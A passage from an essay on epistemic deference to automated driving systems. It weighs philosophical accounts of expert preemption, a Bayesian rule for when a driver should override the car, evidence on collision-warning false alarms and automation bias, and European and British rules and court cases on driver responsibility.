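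The man's turned head is harder to judge, because she sees it only in the last few seconds and must interpret it at once. Worsnip gives a reason for leaving one's own judgment out in such cases. An ideally rational person could give an expert's judgment great weight and her own a little, but real people overrate their own judgment. They may do better to ignore it, especially if giving it its proper weight would hardly change the result. Worsnip also suggests that below some threshold of competence, using one's own judgment only makes things worse, as when an untrained person tries to interpret climate data.

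Neither point counts against using the school's hours, which take no skill to understand, but both weigh more heavily against relying on a vague unease about what is behind a van. For most drivers, reading a pedestrian's behaviour falls somewhere between these extremes, and only studies of drivers can show how well they do it under time pressure.

Lange also claims that weighing preserves experts' skill, because having to look out for the four conditions keeps them engaged. An expert who always defers may lose the ability to check the system. Worsnip describes a similar danger for laypeople, who may never learn to think critically about a subject if they always defer on it, and so will still need to defer.

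The claim is plausible for a doctor who reads each scan before seeing the AI's diagnosis. It is weaker for a driver, because she still lets the car drive by default. If a condition applies on one trip in fifty, she gets plenty of practice at watching but very little at steering or braking. Watching may preserve her ability to notice a problem, but it cannot fully replace practice at dealing with one.

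### Where Lange and Grundmann still differ

Lange's default is close to Grundmann's restricted version of preemption, in which an expert's judgment cancels only the reasons that the expert has probably considered. The two accounts often imply the same advice for the driver.

| What the driver has noticed | Lange | Grundmann |
|---|---|---|
| Snow outside the tested domain | She withholds deference | The system is not an expert here |
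| Repeated false braking at a bridge | She revisits deference there | It counts if she can establish the errors without using cancelled evidence |
| A police officer's signal | She revisits deference | It counts as evidence of what someone else judges |
| A school about to let out | It counts if the system plausibly did not consider it | It counts if she has reason to believe the system lacks it |
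| A turned head in full view of the cameras | It keeps some weight, but does not suspend deference by itself | It has no weight |
| A manoeuvre that merely seems absurd | It is not one of the four conditions, but the reasons behind the impression keep their weight | The impression is no reason to reject it |

The bridge case complicates Grundmann's view. The driver thinks the braking was false because she saw nothing under the bridge, but the system apparently judged that something was there. If its judgment cancels her evidence, she cannot use what she saw to show that the system made a mistake. Grundmann could reply that an empty road in daylight is easy enough for the driver to judge by eye, or that the driver has outside evidence, such as other drivers passing under the bridge without braking. On Lange's account, the driver can simply count what she saw as evidence against the system's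 judgment.

Grundmann and Lange disagree mainly about evidence that both the driver and the system have. For Grundmann, the man's turned head stops counting once the driver knows the system's judgment, while under Lange's definition it still contributes to what she should believe. Lange's rule does not fit this definition well, because a driver who has noticed only the turned head meets none of the four conditions and must defer. Whether the turned head counts therefore affects how confident she should be that the road is clear, but not what she does.

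The difference between Lange's and Grundmann's accounts can affect what the driver does when she also has evidence of her own. Suppose neither the turned head nor the school's hours would be enough to make her brake, but both together would. Under Lange's definition she can combine them, whereas Grundmann seems to let her use only the school's hours. A defender of Grundmann could answer that the system never considered the turned head in light of the school's hours, so the combination is itself new evidence. If Grundmann accepted this, the two accounts would give the same result here as well.

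Dormandy argues for counting shared evidence. As Jäger presents the argument, a belief is more probable given both an authority's agreement and a person's own supporting reason than given the authority's agreement alone. This covers only reasons that support the authority's belief, so it does not show that a driver's contrary reasons should count. Even a supporting reason raises the probability only if it adds information beyond the authority's judgment.

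The same test applies to the turned head. Suppose a system judges it safe to hold speed at 10,000 junctions and is wrong at 10 of them, so the risk is 1 in 1,000. A pedestrian turns to look at something at 999 of the junctions where the system was right. If a pedestrian also does so at one of the 10 where it was wrong, the risk when a head turns is still 1 in 1,000. The system's judgment then already accounts for everything the turned head could indicate, and Grundmann is right that the driver should ignore the head. But if a pedestrian turns at five of the 10, the risk when a head turns is 5 in 1,004, or about 1 in 200. In that case the system gave the turned heads too little weight, although its cameras recorded all of them.

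Whether shared evidence should count thus depends partly on how well a particular system uses it. Grundmann presumes that an expert has weighed the evidence properly, but Lange argues that AI's opacity makes this hard for users to check. The maker could look for the pattern of errors in recordings from its cars, but the driver has no such records and will experience too few errors to detect it herself.

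Grundmann disagrees more sharply with Lackey than with Lange about whether a judgment's seeming absurd is a reason to doubt it. He accepts that a sense of absurdity is often a useful warning in ordinary life, but he thinks it becomes a bias when people hear from experts, because expert judgments often clash with what laypeople believe and are harder for them to understand. A driver's sense of absurdity could mislead in the same way when a car brakes on an apparently empty road because it has detected a stopped vehicle that the driver cannot see.

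Lackey replies that a claim seems absurd only in light of other things a person knows, and that comparing the two is already a form of weighing. On Lackey's view, the driver does not have to treat the feeling of strangeness as a reason in itself, because she can use the knowledge that produced it. Lange's four conditions do not include strangeness. One odd manoeuvre inside the tested domain is not a recurring error, and if the cameras capture what the driver sees, she has no novel evidence.

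Suppose again that the car accelerates towards what looks like a brick wall. If Lange's rule were the whole account, the driver would have to defer, which cannot be what he intends. His definition gives a better answer, because under it the sight of the wall is still a very strong reason to brake. She doesn't have to decide first whether recognising walls is in the system's domain, as she would on Grundmann's account. She would also brake for a bank of steam that looked like a wall, sometimes wrongly. Lange does not say how strong her evidence must be to outweigh the judgment of a system that has been right at thousands of junctions.

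## How strong a driver's evidence must be to justify an override

How much evidence a driver needs before she overrides the system depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake would be. A simple probability model can combine the two. It helps to start with the narrower question of how often the driver is right when she and the system disagree.

### Who is right when they disagree

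Suppose the driver and the system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is safe to hold speed through the junction. Suppose also that the system is right 99% of the time, the driver is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The driver alone is wrong in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases, and the system alone in 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95%. They therefore disagree in 5.9% of cases, and the driver is right in about 16% of those (0.95 / 5.9).

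She may well feel as sure of herself in these cases as in any others. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that she should rely on what she would have expected beforehand. In the version Wilson quotes in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, a person who discovers a disagreement should give herself the chance of being right that she would have estimated, before thinking the question through, if told that a disagreement would arise. Here that chance is 16%. If she instead judged each dispute by her own view of who was wrong, she would conclude that the system made most of the mistakes. Elga thinks it absurd that anyone could learn in this way that she is the better judge.

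Independent errors are close to the best the driver can hope for. She makes five errors for each of the system's, so even if she were right every time the system was wrong, she would be right in only one disagreement in six. She does much worse if the same conditions mislead them both. For example, if she is also wrong in four fifths of the cases where the system is wrong, she is right in only about 4.5% of their disagreements.

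The 16% also combines two different kinds of disagreement. Suppose one junction in 1,000 has a real hazard, and the driver and the system are each as accurate at dangerous junctions as at safe ones. When she sees danger and the system does not, she is right about one time in 5,200, because safe junctions are so common that her false alarms at them far outnumber the hazards that only she notices. When the system detects danger and she sees none, she is right 99.5% of the time. Pressing the accelerator could still be reckless, since about one time in 190 she would be driving into a real hazard.

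### Adopting the system's probability or letting it decide

A yes-or-no answer leaves out how confident the system is. Much of the philosophical work on deference is therefore about how a person's probabilities should respond to an expert's. Under a popular principle called Reflection, a person who learns that the expert gives a claim a probability of *t* should give it the same probability.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection is too demanding, because experts can doubt their own expertise. If a person supposes that an adviser is the expert, she is certain on that supposition that he is. If the adviser himself is only 70% sure, she cannot adopt all his opinions.

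They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's probabilities settle any decision one might face. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. If a person learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, her own estimate should then be at least *t* too. In symbols, for any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

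An expert must do more than provide information to meet this standard. A faulty device might give an 80% probability to "blocked" whenever the road is clear, and to "clear" whenever it is blocked. A driver who knew about the fault could learn the state of the road from the device, but she would never let it drive. Dorst and colleagues use a case with this structure to argue against a weaker version of Reflection, under which she would count as deferring to the device.

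People usually defer on some questions and not on others. Dorst and colleagues would trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. When deference is limited in this way, a person can satisfy Total Trust without satisfying Reflection, even if the expert has no self-doubt. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on their paper, gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, who only announces one of four probabilities of rain.

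| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often rain follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | always |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% of the time |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% of the time |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | never |

Before hearing a forecast, a listener who knows these figures puts the chance of rain at 40%. If he learns only that Alice's forecast is at least 75%, his probability becomes exactly 75%, which satisfies Total Trust. Her perfect forecasts of 100% make up for her slight overconfidence at 75%. If he learns that her forecast is exactly 75%, his probability becomes 70%, which violates Reflection.

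Suppose a bet pays £28 if it rains and costs £72 if it does not, so it is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%. Without a forecast, the listener declines and gains nothing. If he lets Alice decide, she accepts whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%, and he gains £1.20 a day on average. If he instead decides for himself by combining her forecast with what he knows about her, he accepts only when she says 100%, and he gains about £1.87 a day.

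Now suppose Alice never forecasts 100%. A listener who learns only that her forecast is "at least 75%" will then be 70% confident, so Total Trust fails. He loses £2 on average each time Alice accepts the bet, even though her forecasts would still be much better than his unaided guess by common measures of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person should totally trust an expert about a quantity only if she expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure, not just a popular one. Likewise, a system that assesses the road more accurately than the driver on average may still be the wrong one to rely on for a decision with particular stakes.

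Total Trust suits a car better than Reflection does, because the driver rarely learns the system's exact probability. When the car holds its speed, she learns only that the system's estimate of the danger is below the level at which it would slow down. Unlike the listener, who knew Alice's record at each level of confidence, the driver doesn't know what that level is or how often the system is wrong when its estimate is just below it.

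The case for handing over a decision also depends on shared aims. In the bet, Alice supplies the probabilities, but the listener's own money sets the stakes. In a car, the maker has decided how much risk to accept to avoid a few seconds' delay, and the driver may want to accept less.

### The override rule

Elga shows how a person can combine her own evidence with an adviser's judgment. He imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that a forecaster who does not know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should give rain the probability she would give it if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore it. Likewise, a driver who knows that the school is about to let out should ask how much danger the system would estimate at the junction if it had that information.

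The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move that estimate. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the system is wrong than if it is right. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of the driver's evidence, and let *q* be the chance that the system's action is wrong before she takes that evidence into account. Let *C* be the cost of a needless override and *B* the loss that a needed one averts. The rule follows in three steps:

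1. By Bayes' theorem, her evidence multiplies the odds that the system is wrong by *L*. If *p* is the new chance that it is wrong, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = *L* × *q*/(1 − *q*).
2. On average, an override gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pB* is larger, which means when *p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*B*.
3. So she should override when *L* > (*C*/*B*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose the system's action is wrong once in 100,000 times, so (1 − *q*)/*q* is about 100,000.

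| Override | *C*/*B* | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance of error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 1/1,000 | about 100 | 0.1% |
| Hard braking with a car close behind | 1/20 | about 5,000 | 4.8% |
| A swerve as costly as the crash it averts | 1 | about 100,000 | 50% |

Suppose the driver feels vaguely uneasy at half of the junctions where the system is wrong and at 2% of those where it is right. The likelihood ratio is 25, so her unease raises the chance of an error from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,000, which is still too low to justify even gentle braking.

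Now suppose she sees a child running into the road while the car holds its speed. She would have this experience at 9% of the junctions where the system is wrong, and at one in a million of those where it is right, perhaps because she has mistaken a blowing bag for a child. The experience is therefore 90,000 times as likely when the system is wrong, which raises the chance that it is wrong to about 47%. The system is still slightly more likely to be right because we assumed that it is wrong so rarely, though a clear view in good light might well justify a higher ratio. A 47% chance is far more than she needs to justify braking hard, but slightly too low to justify the swerve.

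Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify an override. If the school's hours have a ratio of 5 and are independent of her unease, the two together have a ratio of 125, which is enough for gentle braking. If she is uneasy because she knows the school is about to let out, the two are not independent, and multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

The result is very sensitive to *q*. If the system were wrong more than once in 25,000 times, her vague unease alone would justify gentle braking. In the first section's example, the system fails at one in ten of the junctions where something blocks the view of a side road. The ratio needed for gentle braking there is only 0.009. Evidence that points neither way has a ratio of 1, so she should slow down even without any sign of danger, unless she has strong evidence that the road is clear.

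*B* also changes as the car approaches. A driver braking at 5 metres per second squared from 50 km/h stops just short of the junction if she starts 20 metres before it, but reaches it at about 35 km/h if she starts 10 metres before it. A late override prevents less of the harm, so it takes stronger evidence to justify the same jolt to the passengers and the same risk of being hit from behind. Waiting can still be worthwhile if she will soon have a better view, but easing off early gives her more time to look and has very little downside.

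When the system brakes and the driver wants to keep going, wrongly overriding it becomes the worse mistake. Suppose it brakes under a familiar railway bridge, where 19 in 20 of its stops are false. Pressing the accelerator when there really is an obstacle might be 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. The rule then requires a ratio of 1,000 × 0.05/0.95, or about 53. A clear daylight view of an empty road might provide that, but her memory of the false stops could not, because *q* already includes it. Even a driver who is 99.5% sure that the system has braked for nothing should usually let it brake, because she would need to be 99.9% sure to override it.

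### Evidence the system has already used

If the system has already used a piece of evidence properly, that evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the previous section's example of the turned heads, the ratio is 1 if pedestrians turn their heads equally often whether the system is right or wrong. If they turn their heads at 10% of the junctions where the system is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, the ratio is 5.

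This makes preemption a special case of the model. If everything the driver knows has a ratio of 1, her evidence doesn't change *q*, and she may as well ignore it. If the system lacks some of her evidence or has handled it badly, the ratio differs from 1 and her evidence changes *q*. The model doesn't assume that a good judge has used all the evidence well.

The ratio is close to 1 only if *q* is the risk in the scene ahead. Suppose a well-calibrated system, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, holds its speed whenever it estimates the risk to be below 1 in 10,000. Its estimate might be 1 in a million on an empty street and 1 in 20,000 beside a parked van. A driver who starts from the average risk is right to think that the van makes this junction more dangerous than most. But the car would have slowed if the risk had reached 1 in 10,000, and gentle braking is worthwhile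 only above about 1 in 1,000, so the van gives her no reason to override. The van might give her one if she cared more about safety than the maker did and wanted to slow down for any risk above 1 in 50,000.

Two parties who combine their opinions without exchanging evidence also risk counting the same evidence twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss a rule called upco, which multiplies one person's odds by the other's. For opinions about objective chances, this in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If the driver and the system each put the chance of a hazard at 1 in 10, upco gives 1 in 82. That could be reasonable if each had separate grounds for thinking the road safe, but not if both were relying on the same view of the same van.

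### Why most collision warnings are false

The same reasoning applies to collision warnings, but the relevant ratio is the probability of a warning when there is a hazard divided by its probability when there is none. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even when a system is sensitive and has few false alarms, a collision can still be quite unlikely after an alarm, because collisions are so rare. In the first section's example, a needless warning sounded at one junction in 100 and there was a real hazard at one in 10,000, so about 99% of the warnings were false. For half of them to be true, the system would have to give needless warnings at only about one junction in 10,000.

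A driver may still be right to respond to a warning that is probably false. If the system in the example never misses a hazard, its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 100. When one junction in 10,000 has a hazard, a ratio of about 10 is enough to justify gentle braking, while hard braking with a car close behind requires about 500. So the driver should ease off and look, and brake hard only if what she sees supports the warning.

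Seaman, Gershon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, measured how often forward collision warnings were serious. Thirty-seven drivers from the Boston area each drove one of two car models from 2016 and 2017 for four weeks. Over about 50,000 miles, the cars gave roughly 2,030 warnings, and analysts judged from video how likely a crash had been each time. They classed only nine warnings as "crash possible and imminent", 4 of 1,790 in one model and 5 of 243 in the other. That is about one warning in 226, or one every 5,600 miles. The analysts may have missed some, since usually only one rated each clip, and newer systems may do better.

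Few of the other warnings were wholly baseless. The analysts failed to find a relevant vehicle that might have caused the warning in only 38 cases. In about 90% of cases there was a vehicle but a crash seemed unlikely. All nine serious warnings involved a vehicle ahead that was slowing or had stopped, while baseless warnings were more common on bends and local roads. A driver who hears a warning and sees brake lights ahead therefore has much stronger evidence than the sound alone provides.

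Drivers seem to react differently to two kinds of needless warning. In *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, Nadler, Young and Fisher distinguish false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary warnings, which have a cause she can see but tell her nothing she needs to know. They cite a study by Lees and Lee in which participants trusted the system more, and braked more in a critical situation, if its earlier warnings had been unnecessary rather than false.

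Nadler and colleagues also use made-up figures to calculate what different alarm settings would cost on a bus route. They assume ten real threats to pedestrians in every 100 miles and a cost of $2 million per collision. They put the chance of hitting someone at 0.1% after a correct alarm, 10% after a missed threat and 1% after a false alarm.

| Threats missed | False alarms | Expected cost per 100 miles |
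|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The system that misses the fewest threats costs much more than the middle one because it gives so many false alarms. Nadler and colleagues warn that the chances of a collision would in practice change with the settings. They suspect that drivers who rarely hear a false alarm grow complacent and so are more likely to hit someone when the system misses a threat.

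One of their examples closely resembles the junction. A van has stopped just before a pedestrian crossing, and a pedestrian might step out from behind it. An attentive driver would foresee this, but the car's sensors can't detect anyone behind the van. The system would give no warning whether or not someone was there, so the lack of a warning isn't evidence that nobody is. A car holding its speed near the van is reassuring only if its software makes some allowance for people its sensors can't detect.

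### What the model leaves out

The driver does not know *q*. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than once in 100,000 junctions, she would have to watch it handle about 300,000 junctions without an error. That would take 41 years at 20 junctions a day, and a software update could make her observations out of date. Makers can collect such figures from whole fleets, but they have less data about particular situations, such as side roads hidden by vans near schools. The published safety record, which a later section examines, does not directly give the chance that one action at one junction is wrong.

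Her likelihood ratios are no easier to estimate. The driver would have to know how often she feels uneasy when the system is wrong, but she will experience very few of its errors and may not recognise those she does. She and the system may also share blind spots. If fog hides a cyclist from both her and the cameras, her failure to see anyone gives her almost no evidence about whether the system is wrong, though it may feel like confirmation that the road is clear.

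Drivers also do not calculate. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, objects that updating fully on expert reports would require a prior probability for every report that any expert might make. He considers the reply that people might reach the right beliefs without working through the sums, just as they catch a ball without doing trigonometry. He accepts this as a defence of a theory that only interprets rational behaviour, but argues that a theory meant to guide people must give them a procedure they can follow. He recommends deference partly because it is simple and usually improves on people's own predictions, even when the expert is imperfect.

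An older experiment suggests that drivers' instincts do not reliably give the right answer. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007), 40 people drove in a simulator while doing simple sums on a screen. When three quarters of the alarms were true, participants ignored 98.3% of the false ones. When only a quarter were true, they ignored 60.7%. Under the model, drivers should instead be readier to ignore alarms when most are false, because each alarm is then weaker evidence of danger. The participants also overestimated how well they could spot a false alarm.

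A driver can still use the rule if someone works out the answer in advance. Researchers with access to fleet data could estimate how often a system fails at junctions where something blocks the view, and the driver could then make a habit of slowing down at those junctions. They could also program the car to slow down there, so that she would not have to decide.

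## Whether the driver should have the final say or not be asked at all

The override rule assumes that the driver decides. Some hold that she should, even where the system assesses the road more accurately than she does. Others hold that nobody should ask her to supervise a system that is nearly always right, because she will do it badly and then take the blame.

### Answering for the outcome and choosing the ends

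If a Level 2 car hits a cyclist, the driver may have to answer for it in court. It would be unfair to blame her for something she had no power to stop, so she must be able to override the system. But by the same reasoning, if she cannot in practice control the car, she should not have to answer for the crash. Anyone who uses this argument to defend her final say therefore needs a separate reason for holding her responsible.

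A better reason for giving her the final say is that driving decisions depend on goals as well as facts. Whether a cyclist is behind the van is a question of fact, but where to go, and how much risk to accept to get there ten seconds sooner, depend on what the driver wants. A patient can believe her surgeon's estimate that an operation has a 2% chance of killing her and still refuse the operation. Likewise, a driver can believe that the risk at the junction is only 1 in 20,000 and still slow down because that is more risk than she wants to take.

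The driver's authority over goals such as speed is limited, because much of the risk falls on other people. She may usually be more careful than the system, but not much less careful. Tesla's assisted driving system used to let European drivers set a speed up to 50% above the posted limit. Under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla cut this to 10%, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the highest setting from 75 to 55 km/h. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 43 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 23 metres from 55 km/h.

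A driver can also choose the ends without controlling the car from second to second. She could set a lower speed or a more cautious style before she leaves home, and a passenger in a driverless taxi still chooses the destination. The argument from ends therefore supports letting the driver decide how cautious the car should be and stop it when she wants, but not letting her press the accelerator because she disagrees with the system about whether the road is clear.

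### Following the system against the evidence

Another argument for giving the driver the final say is that people give up part of their agency when they follow a machine against what they can see. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) make this argument in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* about pilots, doctors and others who work with automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such advice when other evidence conflicts with it. In its weak form, a person follows the system without checking readily available evidence. In its strong form, she follows it despite having taken in the contrary evidence.

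A driver shows weak automation bias if she never glances at the side road because the car seems to be driving well. She may show the strong form if she sees the man's turned head, concludes that a cyclist is coming and still doesn't brake, because the car is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence but think the strong form is a different failing, because the driver looked and then discounted what she found.

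They illustrate the weak form with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a computer's help. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of commission (doing something wrong because the system advised it) by 65.8% compared with no advice. It raised errors of omission (the kind a driver would make by failing to brake at the junction) by 33.3%.

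Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's conflicting recommendation. This made 38 of those estimates worse and 29 better.

Neither experiment involved drivers, and the second shows how hard it is to identify strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 harmful changes as biased, but an expert could not tell at the time which changes would turn out to be harmful. In the previous section's example, the driver was right in only 16% of her disagreements with the system. If she knew that, it would usually be reasonable for her to let the system continue despite her own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at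 a task they cannot check. They object to deference when a person has good reason to distrust the output in a particular case. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, yet accepts its score for an applicant who does gig work.

Jovchevski and colleagues offer two accounts of the harm, one of which concerns autonomy. A radiologist sees two well-established warning signs in a scan and judges that the growth is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the system classed it as benign. He is acting against his own belief. They concede that this account does not cover someone who is unsure and trusts the system more than herself, since she is acting on her own overall judgment. They suspect that she is no longer revising her beliefs properly if her trust does not fall as the system's errors accumulate. However, few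 drivers will see enough errors for this to apply to them.

They have another argument about autonomy, which they consider stronger and which also applies to her. A person who defers despite contrary evidence, they argue, has stopped seeing herself as a legitimate authority on the decision, so her action is not fully her own. They attribute this partly to machines' reputation for objectivity and partly to workplaces where staff must justify any departure from a system's advice. A private driver has no employer to satisfy, but she may still lose confidence in her judgment after years of letting the car drive. However, if she defers because she knows she is seldom right when she and the car disagree, she may have an accurate view of her ability.

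Their other account of the harm concerns duty. Where lives are at stake, they argue, the person in charge must justify a decision with reasons specific to the case, and the system's good record is not enough by itself. They draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics hold that a machine cannot respect the dignity of the people it kills. The comparison with driving is weak, because neither the car nor the driver is trying to harm anyone. The cyclist mainly wants not to be hit, and a driver who defers to the system because this gives the cyclist the best chance of avoiding that shows concern for him.

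The argument from duty may also count against having a driver supervise the system. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error that results from a person's deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a system that openly decided alone. If so, a supervisor who cannot exercise real judgment in three seconds may be worse than no supervisor.

### What the law asks of drivers

At Level 2 the law gives the driver the final say. Under Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, the system must never limit her ability to intervene, and she remains responsible even for manoeuvres it starts. UNECE requires the car to check that her hands are on the wheel, her eyes are on the road, or both. If she ignores its warnings, the car must stop itself. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly measure whether she is paying attention.

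According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a UN working party adopted a draft second series of amendments to the regulation in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects.

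Europe's decisions on Tesla in 2026 have tested this division of labour. In April the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system then called Full Self-Driving Supervised. According to RDW's *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, the car is not self-driving and the driver remains responsible. She may take her hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and sensors check that she is watching the road.

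Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system does not fully comply with Regulation 171, so RDW used an EU exemption procedure that lets other countries recognise its approval. About a dozen have done so. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, tightened its monitoring of drivers and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the responsible EU committee held two meetings without a vote.

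The next meeting is on 15 December 2026. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that France has said it will vote in favour and that Germany's transport minister supports EU-wide approval. Jakobi writes that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

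RDW's safety case depends heavily on the system monitoring the driver who supervises it. RDW first said that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. Its later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary discussion in June, calls the system "at least as safe". Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that RDW tested the system for more than 3,000 hours but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The driver, who is responsible for the car, therefore cannot read RDW's detailed reasons for deciding that she could supervise it.

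Under Regulation 157, the driver of a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road, but the car checks that she is in her seat, belted and awake, using signs such as blinking. The regulation leaves liability to national law. German law lets her turn her attention away from traffic, but she must take over when the system prompts her to or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. Her final say isn't absolute, because Regulation 157 allows the system to weaken or suppress her input if it would cause an imminent collision.

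Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives; a company is responsible for that instead. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again if she fails to take over in the time allowed after a request. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

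A user-in-charge who brakes because she doubts the system's response to a cyclist is driving again and loses her immunity for what follows. So she has a legal reason to leave the system alone, while a Level 2 driver with the same doubt has a legal reason to intervene. Neither reason depends on whether the driver or the system is more likely to be right.

### How one jury divided the blame

American courts can divide responsibility between the driver and the maker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 100 km/h while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked Chevrolet that Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend were standing beside, killing her and severely injuring him.

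Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault and had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% to blame, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports. Tesla must pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation also supported Tesla, stressing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a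 business group, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

If the verdict stands, a maker may be liable even when the driver has a duty to supervise. The driver still bore twice as much of the blame as Tesla.

### Bainbridge's case against supervision

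The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why supervision goes wrong in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument carries over to cars:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable. They leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.
2. The person now has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
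3. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could watch for her, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails.
4. Her skills fade without practice, and she needs time to work out what is going on before she can act. Yet she has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal.
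5. If the system makes better and faster decisions than she can, she cannot check them as they are made. She can only ask whether they look acceptable, and if they don't, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail.
6. The more reliable the system is, the less practice she gets. The best systems may therefore need the most investment in training people.

Suppose a car needs its driver to prevent a crash once every 150,000 km. If she drives 15,000 km a year, she will have to do this once in ten years, without knowing when. She must be ready on every trip to do something she may never have done before.

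The half-hour limit has weaker support than some other steps in the argument, because it comes from laboratory tasks much duller than driving on a busy street. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the traffic when they had some incentive to stay attentive, probably because they had attention to spare.

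De Winter and colleagues also found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skill, partly because a proper test would have to keep people from practising for a long time. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model plane on target, then stopped for one or two years. When they resumed, they did worse at first than at the end of their training. Other research suggests that people retain continuous skills like this one well and forget procedures sooner. If so, a driver may still steer competently after years of automation but forget what to do when a particular function fails.

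The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, applies the same reasoning to Tesla in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. It argues that drivers supervise a system worse as it appears more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. Whether the roads become more dangerous as a result depends on how good the supervision was to begin with.

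Suppose a system makes ten dangerous errors per million kilometres and the driver catches half of them, so she misses five. An improved version makes one error over the same distance. Even if she pays less attention and catches only a tenth of its errors, she misses an average of 0.9 per million kilometres, so the car is safer than before. But if she had caught 95% of the original system's errors, she would have missed only 0.5, and switching to the improved system would make the car more dangerous.

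Bainbridge suggested better displays, regular manual practice and training on simulators, and did not conclude that people should be removed. Employers can require pilots and plant operators to do this practice and training, but private drivers don't have to practise emergencies after they pass their test.

### Why Google stopped asking the driver

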